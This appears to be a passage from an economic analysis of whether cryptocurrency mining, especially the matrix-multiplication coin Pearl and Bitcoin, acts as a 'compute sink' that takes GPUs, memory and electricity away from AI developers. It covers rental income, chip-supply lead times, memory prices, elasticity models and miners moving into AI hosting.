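| About 10 November | $1.48 | 101.3 EH/s | 169,000 | $1.4 million |
| About 14 November | $1.54 | 83.7 EH/s | 139,000 | $1.5 million |

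Miners' revenue fell by 77 per cent between early June and early August, but the hash rate hardly changed. At that point, an RTX 3090 earned about 87 cents a day, far less than it would plausibly cost to rent, and used about 84 cents of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of the remaining miners must have owned their cards and had cheap power, or expected the coin to recover. The hash rate quadrupled when the coin did recover.

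In November the network was therefore about a quarter as large as the biggest AI data centre, and made up 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. It paid about $8.50 a day for each H100's worth of hash rate, or $3,100 a year. On the earlier section's figures, a miner who bought H100s would need about $13,200 a year per H100 to break even. Miners were therefore running about four times as much hardware as Pearl's reward could have paid for new, so most of that hardware probably had no better-paid use.

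Rental income points the same way. MiningBoard lists what each card earns per day from mining, after electricity, and from AI users who rent it:

| Card | 22 June: mining / rental | August: mining / rental | Mid-November: mining / rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 | $2.07 / $4.04 | $0.96 / $2.36 | $1.37 / $4.57 |
| RTX 4090 | $4.08 / $5.61 | $2.05 / $3.56 | $2.80 / $7.82 |
| RTX 5090 | $5.71 / $12.39 | $2.90 / $5.34 | $3.94 / $10.70 |
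| H100 SXM | not listed | $6.65 / $39.40 | $8.77 / $38.45 |

The H100 SXM, the H100 version that AI data centres use most, earned six times as much from AI rental as from mining in MiningBoard's August listing, and still more than four times as much in November. These figures are rough, since the rent of another H100 version was $27.68 a day in one November listing and $50.98 in another. MiningBoard may also gain from making rental look attractive, because it links to the sign-up pages of rental marketplaces. Cards offered for rent are also idle between customers, and MiningBoard's *GPU Mining vs AI Rental* (2026) gives 60 to 85 per cent as the typical time in use. If the listed rents assume full use, an RTX 4090 in June could have earned more from mining than from a rental that was busy 60 per cent of the time, but an H100 in August or November could not.

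These listings also weaken Basu's estimate. Between August and November the RTX 4090's rent more than doubled while the H100 SXM's fell slightly. Miners can't have bid up the 4090, because renting one cost $7.82 a day and mining on it earned about half that. Owners who mined on their own cards did keep them off the rental market, but they earned less than they would have by renting them out. More likely, the rent rose because AI users wanted more gaming cards. If AI demand alone can raise gaming-card rents without raising H100 rents, the gap between the two in May doesn't measure the effect of mining.

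Mining probably raised the rent of gaming cards sharply for a few weeks in late May and early June, when it paid more than AI users did. There is no good evidence that it kept rents high after that, even in November, when the network was four times as large.

### What it would take to outbid AI users

Philpot quotes Mike San Miguel, who sells GPUs at the mining company Luxor, as saying that the best hardware for Pearl is GPUs that lack the fast networking required for large-scale AI training and have little place in the AI rental market. He called mining with them "a great way to use up equipment". Luxor profits from selling such GPUs, but his claim is consistent with the rental figures.

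Pearl would have to pay miners about $15 million a day to hold one per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents, at the mid-November rent of $38 a day each. That is nearly eleven times what it paid on 10 November, and would require a coin price of about $16.

Such a price is less far-fetched for Pearl than for Bitcoin, because Pearl issues coins so quickly. The reward formula in Pearlonomics' *PRL Live Production Cost* implies that about 375 million coins existed on 10 November, and that miners will receive another 294 million over the following year. Pearl's existing coins are therefore worth only about $1.30 for each dollar of yearly reward, compared with about $120 for Bitcoin. The difficulty is finding buyers for the new coins, which are worth over $1 million a day at November's price and would be worth more than ten times that at $16. The reward per block will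 fall by about 31 per cent over the year, so the price has to rise by 45 per cent to keep the mining budget steady.

### The case that the work is useful

Pearl's backers describe it as "2-for-1" because a company that already multiplies matrices for AI can collect coins from the same calculation. They don't intend it as a sink for compute. Together AI, which rents out computing and runs AI models for customers, signed an exclusive partnership with Pearl in May. The company offered a version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, at a 25 per cent discount that the coins were meant to pay for. Together AI's *Gemma-4-31B-it-Pearl* lists the price as $0.28 per million tokens read and $0.86 per million written.

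The discount is plausible. At mid-November prices, 600 TH/s earned about $10 a day, or 26 per cent of an H100 SXM's rent. A provider whose machines mined all day while serving customers could pass about that much on to them, and in that case Pearl would subsidise AI.

Philpot writes that Together AI's service produced mining proofs from genuine inference, but Basu says that Together AI ran the model separately from the mining network and used coin income to lower the price. Customers would see the same discount either way. By November, Together AI had listed the model as unavailable on its serverless service, where customers pay by the token.

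Philpot and Basu agree that most miners had no customers. Philpot calls most of the mining "AI-shaped proof-of-work" and says it could become useful if paid demand grew faster than speculation. Basu estimates that a miner who also ran inference would lose 10 to 30 per cent of their hash rate. The miner would gain nothing unless somebody paid for the answers. Another obstacle is that Pearl works only with whole numbers from −64 to 64, while many AI calculations use other number formats.

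If those obstacles went away, AI companies would drive the other miners out. A company with paying customers has to cover only the small overhead of mining, while someone who multiplies random matrices has to cover the whole cost of the card and its power. As AI companies joined, the difficulty would rise until multiplying random matrices was no longer profitable, and Pearl would stop diverting compute from AI. The subsidy per chip would shrink too. At November's rate, Pearl's rewards were worth about $520 million a year, or $13 per H100-equivalent if spread over 40 million of them.

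Someone who wanted a sink could close this loophole with a simpler scheme that Komargodski and colleagues describe and reject. It uses completely random noise, which takes two more full multiplications to remove. An AI company would therefore spend less by doing its own work and mining separately than by combining the two. The puzzle would still run best on chips that multiply matrices, but nobody could collect the reward as a by-product of AI work.

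Even that puzzle would not need every part of an AI accelerator. In Basu's tests, mining used less than 30 per cent of a card's memory bandwidth, and it needs almost no communication between cards. A chip designer could keep the matrix circuits and leave out the high-bandwidth memory and fast networking. A large enough reward would pay for such a chip, as it did for Bitcoin's ASICs. Its production would compete with AI for advanced wafers but not for memory.

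## How chip makers respond to lasting demand

A compute sink raises the price of whatever it buys, which gives manufacturers a reason to make more. The faster they do so, the less the sink affects AI developers, but increasing production takes between a few months and five years. How much manufacturers add depends on whether they expect the new demand to last.

### How long new supply takes

Making a wafer of advanced chips takes more than a thousand steps and three to five months. Cutting it up, packaging the chips and testing them takes several more weeks, so even a manufacturer with idle machines needs about half a year to turn a new order into finished accelerators. A manufacturer already at full capacity can only move wafers from another customer or get slightly more out of its existing lines. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief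 executive, C.C. Wei, described several such measures, including converting machines from the 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one.

Larger increases need new machines and buildings. Epoch AI estimates how long each step takes, and roughly how much a single AI developer has to spend on compute before that step becomes the main obstacle:

| Step | Developer's spending on compute | Lead time |
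|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Adding a lot of capacity to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Expanding an existing fab takes two years, mainly because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important machines, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them. The fab then has to install the machines and learn to run them with few defects. A new fab in Arizona takes about three years to build, and permits can add more time. Developers can sometimes build data centres much faster than the times in the table. Elon Musk's company xAI finished Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

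Wei said new chip capacity takes more than five years, longer than Epoch AI's figure, but that includes developing a new process and the chips that use it. Copying an existing fab is quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and expected volume production in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). That is less than two years, although TSMC had probably started preparing before the announcement.

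Because of these lead times, a large sink would keep hardware scarce for longer than a small one. Voltage Park's $500 million bought chips that Nvidia could replace in about half a year. A sink that held a quarter of the world's compute would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and manufacturers would need to build new fabs to replace that hardware. AI developers would be short of hardware for several years if the sink's money lasted that long.

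### Shortage, double ordering and glut

Because supply takes so long to respond to demand, the chip industry swings between shortages and gluts. In a shortage, suppliers ration their chips, so a buyer who needs 100 and expects to get half of any order asks for 200. Other buyers place the same order with two suppliers. Manufacturers then overestimate demand by a wide margin and start building new production lines. When those lines open, buyers cancel their extra orders and use up their stocks before they buy again. Prices collapse and manufacturers stop investing, which leads to the next shortage.

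The pandemic set off a cycle of this kind. In early 2020 carmakers expected sales to fall and cancelled their chip orders, and chip manufacturers gave the capacity to makers of computers and games consoles. Car sales soon recovered, but by then the fabs were full. The wait for chips from Broadcom, a large American supplier, grew from 12 weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in April 2021.

Manufacturers then invested heavily. TSMC's capital spending rose from $17 billion in 2020 to $36 billion in 2022. By then people were buying fewer PCs and phones, and TSMC's revenue fell by nine per cent in 2023. Memory prices fell so far that the three main makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, lost billions of dollars on memory and cut production. Ethereum's miners had been buying during the shortage, but most of the fabs that manufacturers started in 2021 opened after the Merge had ended Ethereum mining.

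Nvidia had a glut of stock after each mining boom. Its inventory doubled from $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion in the year to January 2019, and gaming revenue in the last quarter of that year was 45 per cent lower than a year earlier. In the year to January 2023, inventory doubled from $2.6 billion to $5.2 billion, and Nvidia took charges of about $2.2 billion for stock it didn't expect to sell and orders it couldn't cancel. Mining explains less of the second glut than of the first, because gamers were also buying fewer cards and some of the charges were for data-centre chips.

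### Why a sink that may vanish draws little new supply

A manufacturer has no reason to build a new plant if it expects a boom to end before the plant opens. Suppose a plant takes three years to build, can then run for ten, and needs five years of sales to pay for itself. If the extra demand has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing each year, there is only a one-in-eight chance that it will last until the plant opens, and the owner can expect an average of three months of sales from it. If the chance is 5 per cent a year, the owner can expect almost seven years of sales, so the plant is worth building.

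Chip makers treated mining as temporary demand. TSMC's chairman refused to add capacity for miners in 2018, and the company spent $10.5 billion on capital that year, slightly less than in 2017. In August 2018 Nvidia told investors to expect no further revenue from mining. During the second boom, chip makers knew that Ethereum's developers planned to end mining, though nobody knew exactly when.

Manufacturers also check whether the demand behind an order is real. Wei told analysts that TSMC doesn't simply add up its customers' forecasts, since every customer's chief executive is paid to be optimistic. He believed each was telling the truth, but said that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC also looks at its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in inventory. If someone bought accelerators to lock them in a warehouse, such checks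 might lead TSMC to leave that demand out of its plans. The purchases would still take chips from AI developers, but TSMC would then build less to replace them.

Buyers who want more capacity can commit money in advance. Large buyers of memory increasingly sign long-term supply agreements, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). SemiAnalysis describes AI companies that rent whole clusters for four or five years, some of which pay more than 20 per cent up front. A government or a rich donor could make the same kind of promise on behalf of a sink. A proof-of-work network can't, because nobody is in charge of it and its budget depends on the future price of a coin. A mining company can sign a contract, but few would want to after Bitmain wrote down its advance payments to TSMC.

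Anyone designing a sink therefore faces a tradeoff. Manufacturers add little supply in response to a volatile sink, so almost every chip it takes comes from another buyer, but it may collapse before those buyers lose much. A permanent sink has time to do damage, but manufacturers expand production to meet its demand. The most effective sink would last for many years while everybody expected it to fail. Bitcoin has come fairly close to that, but its miners don't use the chips that AI needs.

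AI demand has made it less important to manufacturers whether a sink will last. If a sink disappeared in 2026, AI companies would take over its capacity, so building for it would carry little risk. But AI demand has already led manufacturers to expand quickly, and a sink with one or two per cent of AI's budget would hardly change their plans.

### The AI boom as a test of supply

AI companies have now been buying more chips every year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which makes their boom the best available test of how manufacturers respond to lasting demand. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading accelerators, and its accounts show a slow start:

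| Year | TSMC's revenue | Capital spending | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $57 billion | $30 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $76 billion | $36 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $69 billion | $30 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $90 billion | $30 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $122 billion | $41 billion | 33% |
| 2026 (company forecast) | About $176 billion | $60–64 billion | About 35% |

TSMC's capital spending stayed below its 2022 level for the first two years of the AI boom, then reached $40.9 billion in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). In July 2026 the company raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it raised its sales forecast but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC still invests a much smaller share of its revenue than it did in 2021, although it now earns more on each wafer.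 The analysts whose forecasts 张 collected expected it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027.

TSMC could supply the early AI boom without many new fabs because a slump in phone and PC sales had left spare capacity on its advanced production lines. Buyers during the pandemic had, in effect, paid for capacity that AI developers later used. If manufacturers built new fabs to supply a compute sink and the sink then collapsed, AI developers could benefit in the same way.

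Packaging capacity, the main bottleneck in 2023, grew much faster. Analysts estimate that TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month with its CoWoS method at the end of 2023, and about 75,000 two years later. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's managers called wafers the main bottleneck for AI in January 2026, but in July Wei said packaging was still so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both packaging and the two newest processes were still in short supply in September.

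TSMC's quarterly revenue from high-performance computing, which is mostly AI, rose from about $7 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to $26.5 billion three years later. Some of that increase came from higher prices and more expensive processes, but TSMC clearly makes far more AI silicon than it did in 2023.

The H100 shortage of 2023 lasted about two years, but AI companies soon outgrew the new supply. In 2023 and early 2024, companies struggled to get H100s. By October 2025, the price of renting one on a one-year contract had fallen to $1.70 an hour, as cloud companies competed to fill idle machines and Nvidia's next generation of chips arrived. Demand then jumped again, and SemiAnalysis reports that the same contract cost $2.35 an hour by March 2026. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before late summer, and AI companies were renewing their leases on old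 H100s, so few of those chips came back onto the market.

### The memory shortage

Memory makers have been slower to respond. High-bandwidth memory is made from DRAM, the working memory in every computer, but each gigabit takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM. The makers cut production after the 2022–23 slump, then moved lines to high-bandwidth memory for AI, which left less capacity for everything else. AI companies also began to buy more ordinary servers, which need ordinary DRAM, to run agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks).

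The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (TrendForce, *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to $192.6 billion a year later (Yicai, *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%*, 2026).

These prices allow a rough estimate of supply elasticity. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI accelerators, and wafer prices wouldn't give a good one because TSMC charges less than it could in a shortage. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase, so TSMC rations wafers instead. Memory makers do raise prices fourfold or fivefold.

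The best figures are for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 400 per cent higher than a year earlier, but manufacturers shipped only 14 per cent more bits, as Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports. The average price per bit must therefore have risen about 4.4-fold. If the price caused all of the extra output, the one-year elasticity was

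ln(1.14) / ln(4.4) ≈ 0.09.

The true figure is probably lower, because manufacturers ship more bits in most years even when prices are flat. DRAM supply was no more responsive to price at first. Samsung's average DRAM price rose about 40 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, while its shipments grew by a low single-digit percentage, according to Evertiq (2026). This implies a supply elasticity of about 0.06.

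A sink is far more effective at a supply elasticity of 0.09 than at the 1.5 assumed for the first section's imaginary market. If other buyers had a demand elasticity of 0.5 in both cases, they would lose 85 of every 100 units the sink bought, compared with 25 in the imaginary market. Memory in 2026 is an extreme case because manufacturers had no spare production lines. Supply was much more elastic on the vast.ai rental market in May, where miners found hundreds of idle gaming cards.

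The shortage has already left AI developers with less hardware. SemiAnalysis reports that some server makers raised the price of AI servers by more than the extra cost of memory, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. The 2027 figure may be too high. TrendForce expects these companies' total capital spending to grow by 50 per cent that year, so a 68 per cent share would mean that they spend nine per cent less on everything else, including processors and buildings, which is hard to reconcile with TSMC's plans.

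Memory makers have the money to expand. TechInsights expects the three largest to generate roughly $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the whole previous decade. But they need time to build, and they have reason to fear another glut. Yicai reported in November that Goldman Sachs thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM in 15 years, but that the bank was cautious about 2028 and had cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix.

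Forecasters expect memory prices to rise more slowly before they start to fall. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) imply that ordinary DRAM will cost between 8 and 31 per cent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. According to Yicai, long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases, and this also limits the increases. If the forecasts are right, memory will have stayed scarce for more than two years after prices took off, even though its makers have never had a stronger reason to expand.

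### Whether miners paid for better AI chips

The LessWrong commenter who answered Drescher in 2021 thought that miners' money had helped pay for better GPUs and more fabs, and so had sped up AI. Miners did bring Nvidia noticeable revenue. Nvidia took in $14.1 billion over the five quarters to July 2018. It estimated that about $600 million of this, or 4 per cent, came from mining, while the RBC analyst estimated $1.95 billion, or 14 per cent. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 60 per cent, those sales would have produced a gross profit of between $0.4 billion and $1.2 billion, compared with the $2.5 billion Nvidia spent on research and development over the same period.

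Estimates for the second boom are less certain. Nvidia sold $550 million of mining-only cards in fiscal 2022, two per cent of its $26.9 billion revenue, but miners mostly bought gaming cards. Bitpro's estimate implies that Ethereum miners bought about 9.5 million cards a year. If three quarters of those used Nvidia's chips and Nvidia received $300 for each, mining brought the company about $2.1 billion a year, or eight per cent of its fiscal 2022 revenue. Nvidia spent $5.3 billion on research that year.

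Without miners, Nvidia would still have earned much of that $2.1 billion by selling many of the same cards to gamers at the same list price. Its suppliers were producing as much as they could in 2021, and gamers were queuing for the cards that miners bought. Resellers probably gained more from the miners than Nvidia did.

Nvidia also didn't need the money from mining for research. It returned $1.25 billion to shareholders in fiscal 2018 and ended fiscal 2022 with $21 billion in cash and securities. When mining collapsed, it kept increasing its research budget, by 32 per cent in fiscal 2019 and 39 per cent in fiscal 2023. The timing of its AI chips doesn't suggest that mining had a large effect either. Nvidia announced the V100 in May 2017, when the first boom had barely started, and the A100 in May 2020, before the second. Money from the first boom could have helped fund the A100, but by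 then Nvidia's data-centre business was growing fast enough to justify a new chip without miners.

Miners could still have lowered the cost of chips by giving manufacturers practice. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that between 1974 and 1992 the cost of a memory chip fell by about 20 per cent each time a company doubled the total number it had ever made. At that rate, adding ten per cent to the total lowers the cost by three per cent. Mining chips took close to a fifth of TSMC's 16- and 20-nanometre capacity, by value, in one quarter of 2017. They were a much smaller part of everything TSMC ever made on those lines, so three per cent is a generous estimate of how much the practice lowered its costs.

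Little of that saving would have lasted. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips did little to reduce the cost of the next, and that companies learned about a third as much from a rival's output as from their own. Samsung made the processors in most of the second boom's graphics cards, so TSMC learned less from them than it would have from making the same number itself.

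A larger market might also persuade companies to invent more, even if they already have enough money. The best evidence comes from medicines, where estimates vary widely. Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) estimated that a one per cent larger market for a type of drug leads to four to six per cent more new drugs of that type. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois and colleagues, 2015) put the effect at only 0.23 per cent. If mining enlarged Nvidia's market by eight per cent, the lower estimate implies about two per cent more innovation and the higher ones more than 30 per cent.

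The low end is much more plausible for mining. Acemoglu and Linn studied changes that drug companies could foresee decades ahead, such as an ageing population, while Nvidia expected its miners to leave. Miners also wanted cheap, fast memory and had no use for the matrix circuits that matter most to AI. Mining may have made AI hardware a few per cent cheaper or better for a short time, which would be far too small an effect to see in Epoch AI's data on AI training. A permanent sink that bought AI accelerators would improve the next generation of chips more, because designers would have a reason to plan for it and its miners would want the same improvements as AI developers.

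### Buying chips or capping production

Governments could cap the production of AI chips, a milder version of Krueger's proposal to get rid of advanced AI chips and the fabs that make them. A cap and a sink can deprive AI developers of the same number of chips, but a sink leads to more fabs and a cap to fewer.

Suppose that all the existing buyers in the imaginary market of 1,000 chips a month are AI developers, and that someone wants to leave them with 900. If a government limits production to 900, the price rises by 20 per cent and manufacturers can't respond by making more. A sink also has to raise the price by 20 per cent to reduce AI developers' purchases to 900, but at that price manufacturers make 300 more chips a month. The sink must therefore buy 400 of the 1,300 chips made each month.

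| | No intervention | Cap | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made per month | 1,000 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Chips bought by AI developers | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Chips bought by the sink | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Change in price | None | +20% | +20% |

While they last, the cap and the sink leave AI developers equally short of chips. If the government lifts the cap, manufacturers need time to replace the fabs they closed and build the ones they never started. If the sink runs out of money, manufacturers still have fabs that can make 1,300 chips a month and need other customers. For AI developers to buy all those chips, the price would have to fall by about two-thirds, from 20 per cent above its original level to 60 per cent below it. Some fabs might close first, but AI developers would still end up with more chips than if the sink had never existed.

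The sink's own chips could make the rebound worse. After three years it would have bought 14,400 of them, more than a year of the market's original output. If those were AI accelerators and the owners sold or rented them out, they would create a compute overhang, a stock of hardware that AI developers can suddenly use. An overhang isn't certain, because old chips lose value as new ones improve, and the millions of cards released by the Merge were little use for advanced AI. The risk is greatest for a sink like Pearl, whose miners can switch an H100 to AI work in an afternoon.

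A cap also has weaknesses. In the example, manufacturers earn eight per cent more revenue from fewer chips, and if the rule limits only the number of chips, they can spend the money on making each one faster. Regulators would have to limit total computing capacity instead, and stop companies in other countries from building fabs to take advantage of the higher price. A sink doesn't need that enforcement, but in the same example its backers would have to buy four chips for every one they kept from AI developers, at a price their purchases had raised by a fifth.

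## Who gives up hardware when miners and AI companies compete

Manufacturers take time to replace the chips a sink buys, and other buyers go without in the meantime. In the first section's imaginary market, displacement was 0.25 if all of those buyers were AI developers. But most chip markets also serve gamers, phone makers and other businesses, and the buyers most sensitive to price give up the most chips.

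### How the loss divides

Suppose a sink starts to buy a share s of everything the market sells, and the price rises by a fraction p. Manufacturers respond by making more chips, and their extra output is e_S × p of the original market, where e_S is the supply elasticity. AI developers, who bought a share w_A of the chips beforehand, free up w_A × e_A × p by buying fewer, where e_A is their demand elasticity, ignoring the minus sign. Everyone else, with share w_O and elasticity e_O, frees up w_O × e_O × p. The price stops rising when these amounts add up to s, so

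p = s / (e_S + w_A e_A + w_O e_O)

and AI developers' purchases fall by e_A × p.

Suppose that in a market of 1,000 chips a month, AI developers buy 700 with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, other buyers take 300 with an elasticity of 1.5, and a sink then buys 100.

| | Supply elasticity 0.2 | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in price | 10% | 3.6% |
| Extra chips made | 20 | 71 |
| Chips other buyers give up | 45 | 16 |
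| Chips AI developers give up | 35 | 13 |
| Fall in AI developers' purchases | 5% | 1.8% |

With the lower supply elasticity, the other buyers start with 30 per cent of the chips but bear more than half of the loss. If AI developers had the other buyers' elasticity of 1.5, AI purchases would fall by 8.8 per cent instead of five. If AI developers were even less sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 0.2, their purchases would fall by 2.5 per cent.

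AI developers lose more when there are fewer other buyers to cut back. If they had been buying all 1,000 chips, the price would rise by 14 per cent and they would give up 71 chips instead of 35. This case is closer to the market for AI accelerators, which gamers don't buy. A sink that bought accelerators would therefore hurt AI developers more per chip than one that bought gaming cards.

The formula works only when the sink's share of the market is small, because it assumes that each further one per cent on the price has the same effect as the first. If the sink took half the market and supply elasticity were 0.2, the formula would give a price rise of 50 per cent and a 25 per cent loss of chips for AI developers. If elasticities stayed constant as the price climbed, the price would actually rise by about 86 per cent and AI developers would lose 27 per cent of their chips.

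A mining sink also gives up hardware when prices rise, because its budget is fixed. In the example, a ten per cent price rise leaves AI developers with five per cent fewer chips, and it would leave miners with nine per cent fewer.

### Contracts and rationing

The formula assumes that chips go to the highest bidder, but chip makers often ration them instead of raising the price. If a seller kept its price fixed and cut every customer's supply equally to supply the sink, AI developers would lose ten per cent in the example, twice as much as when chips go to the highest bidder. They would lose nothing if the seller served its AI customers first.

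Sellers have good reason to put AI companies first because they expect to keep selling to them for years. TSMC also checks the demand behind its orders, and would probably be less willing to supply a buyer that had no use for the chips. Nvidia welcomed miners in 2018, but mostly as customers for gaming cards.

Long-term contracts protect large buyers too. Suppose AI developers in the example have fixed-price contracts for half of their chips and keep all of that half. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price of the remaining chips rises by 12 per cent. Developers without contracts buy six per cent fewer chips, so AI developers as a whole get three per cent fewer. Such a sink would hardly affect AI companies that rent whole clusters for four or five years until they had to renew, but it would immediately raise prices for a university or start-up that buys a few machines at a time.

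The largest AI projects are the most likely to have contracts. A sink could therefore raise prices a lot and take many chips from AI research without slowing the projects it was meant to slow.

### What each side can pay for electricity

Bitcoin miners and AI companies buy different chips, but both need a lot of electricity and a site with a large grid connection. A new connection can take years, so existing ones are scarce. Power is therefore the best place to see the two industries compete directly.

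Mining companies can sell power to AI in two ways. In hosting, they provide a powered and cooled building and the tenant brings the machines. In an AI cloud business, they buy GPUs themselves and rent them out. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026), a newsletter on mining and energy, estimated in early September what each use earned per megawatt-hour (the energy that a one-megawatt site uses in an hour):

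| Use of the electricity | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, Antminer S21 Pro | $113 |
| Bitcoin mining, Antminer S23 Hyd | $179 |
| Hosting AI machines (median) | $175 |
| Zcash mining, Antminer Z15 Pro | $586 |
| AI cloud (median) | $941 |

Miners were keen to switch to hosting even though it earned no more than the newest Bitcoin machines. One reason is that a miner has to buy those machines and pay for power out of the $179, while a hosting tenant brings its own machines and often pays for the power as well. Tenants also sign multi-year contracts. Core Scientific (2026), an American mining company that has moved into hosting, announced 15-year agreements with the chip designer AMD for about 530 megawatts, worth more than $14 billion, or about $200 for every megawatt-hour the sites could supply.

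Mining revenue is not guaranteed. At Bitcoin's price and mining difficulty on 3 December, an S23 Hyd mining machine would earn about $107 per megawatt-hour, 40 per cent less than in September.

The hosting figures are rough because companies rarely publish how much power their tenants use. TheEnergyMag had to estimate it, and the results for individual companies ranged from $86 to $300. The cloud figure isn't comparable with rent because it includes the use of expensive GPUs. Bitdeer, a mining company based in Singapore, had the highest cloud revenue in the group, at about $1,213 per megawatt-hour, but still reported costs above its revenue.

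The cloud figure helps explain why AI companies can outbid miners for power. If the price of electricity doubled from the five cents per kilowatt-hour used in earlier sections to ten cents, an AI cloud's costs would rise by about five per cent of its revenue, but most Bitcoin miners would have to stop. In early December, electricity for the newer of the two machines that Belov compared cost 85 per cent of the machine's revenue, so an increase from five cents to six would have made it run at a loss.

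Mining can earn more than hosting on a small scale, as it did with Zcash, a privacy coin. Zcash's revenue per megawatt-hour was more than three times that of hosting, but it had fallen from above $700 in a little over a week. Zcash pays out a fixed number of coins, so if many Bitcoin miners had moved their power to it, mining difficulty would have risen until the advantage disappeared.

Hut 8 owns mining sites and is turning them over to AI. In November 2026, it agreed to pay American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls, to leave. The payments could reach about $460 million, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), which summarises the companies' SEC filings. For the first 200 megawatts, American Bitcoin expects about $243 million over three years and has 45 days to leave once it receives notice.

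That is $81 million a year, or $46 for each megawatt-hour the miners would have used. At the 3 December bitcoin price of $56,109, the machines using those 200 megawatts would earn about $133 million a year and use about $88 million of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. So Hut 8 is paying almost twice what American Bitcoin could have earned there after paying for electricity, and American Bitcoin keeps the machines. The two companies didn't negotiate at arm's length, so the price is weaker evidence than one set in an open auction.

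### Why Bitcoin's hash rate fell

Bitcoin's network shrank during the first half of 2026. Its difficulty peaked at 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025 and fell to 124.93 trillion by mid-June, a drop of 20 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). A miner needs about 2³² guesses on average to find a block at a difficulty of one, and the network aims for a block every 600 seconds, so

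hash rate = difficulty × 2³² / 600.

The peak therefore corresponds to about 1,117 EH/s and the low to about 894 EH/s.

Mining companies with shares on the stock market cut back faster than the rest. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) estimates their average hash rate from the coins they report. Subtracting it from the network's total gives a figure for everyone else:

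| Average hash rate (EH/s) | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Change over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed miners | 368 | 344 | 319 | −13.4% |
| All other miners | 703 | 649 | 638 | −9.2% |
| Whole network | 1,071 | 993 | 957 | −10.6% |

AI hosting was growing over the same months. TheEnergyMag reports that Core Scientific earned $136.7 million from hosting in the second quarter of 2026, five times what it earned from mining. In *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, Griffin (2026) reports that TeraWulf, another American miner, got $63 million of its $76.2 million third-quarter revenue from AI and similar leases. Keel Infrastructure finished shutting its American mines before it had received anything from AI tenants.

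Both competition from AI and the fall in Bitcoin's price could have driven miners out. The price fell by half, from a peak of about $126,000 in October 2025 (Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI*) to $63,100 at the end of July. In the free-entry condition, N = R / c, a lower coin price reduces the reward R, while AI companies' demand for power raises the cost c of a machine. Both reduce the number of machines N, so the hash rate alone isn't enough to tell which of them drove miners out.

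The price fall was more than enough to explain the decline. By late July, a block's reward was worth half as much in dollars, but difficulty had fallen by only a fifth. Miners had already paid for their ASICs, so most kept running them. (ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts the fall in revenue per block at 74 per cent, but it starts from the 6.25-coin reward that Bitcoin halved in April 2024.) Many miners were losing money before the worst of the price fall. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reported in December that mining revenue per unit of computing power had recently hit a record low, below the median listed miner's total costs.

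The hash rate also recovered when the price did. Between late July and 29 October 2026, Bitcoin's price rose 29 per cent to about $81,300, and its mining difficulty rose 18 per cent to 148.36 trillion. The price then dropped by about a fifth in two weeks, and difficulty fell nine per cent.

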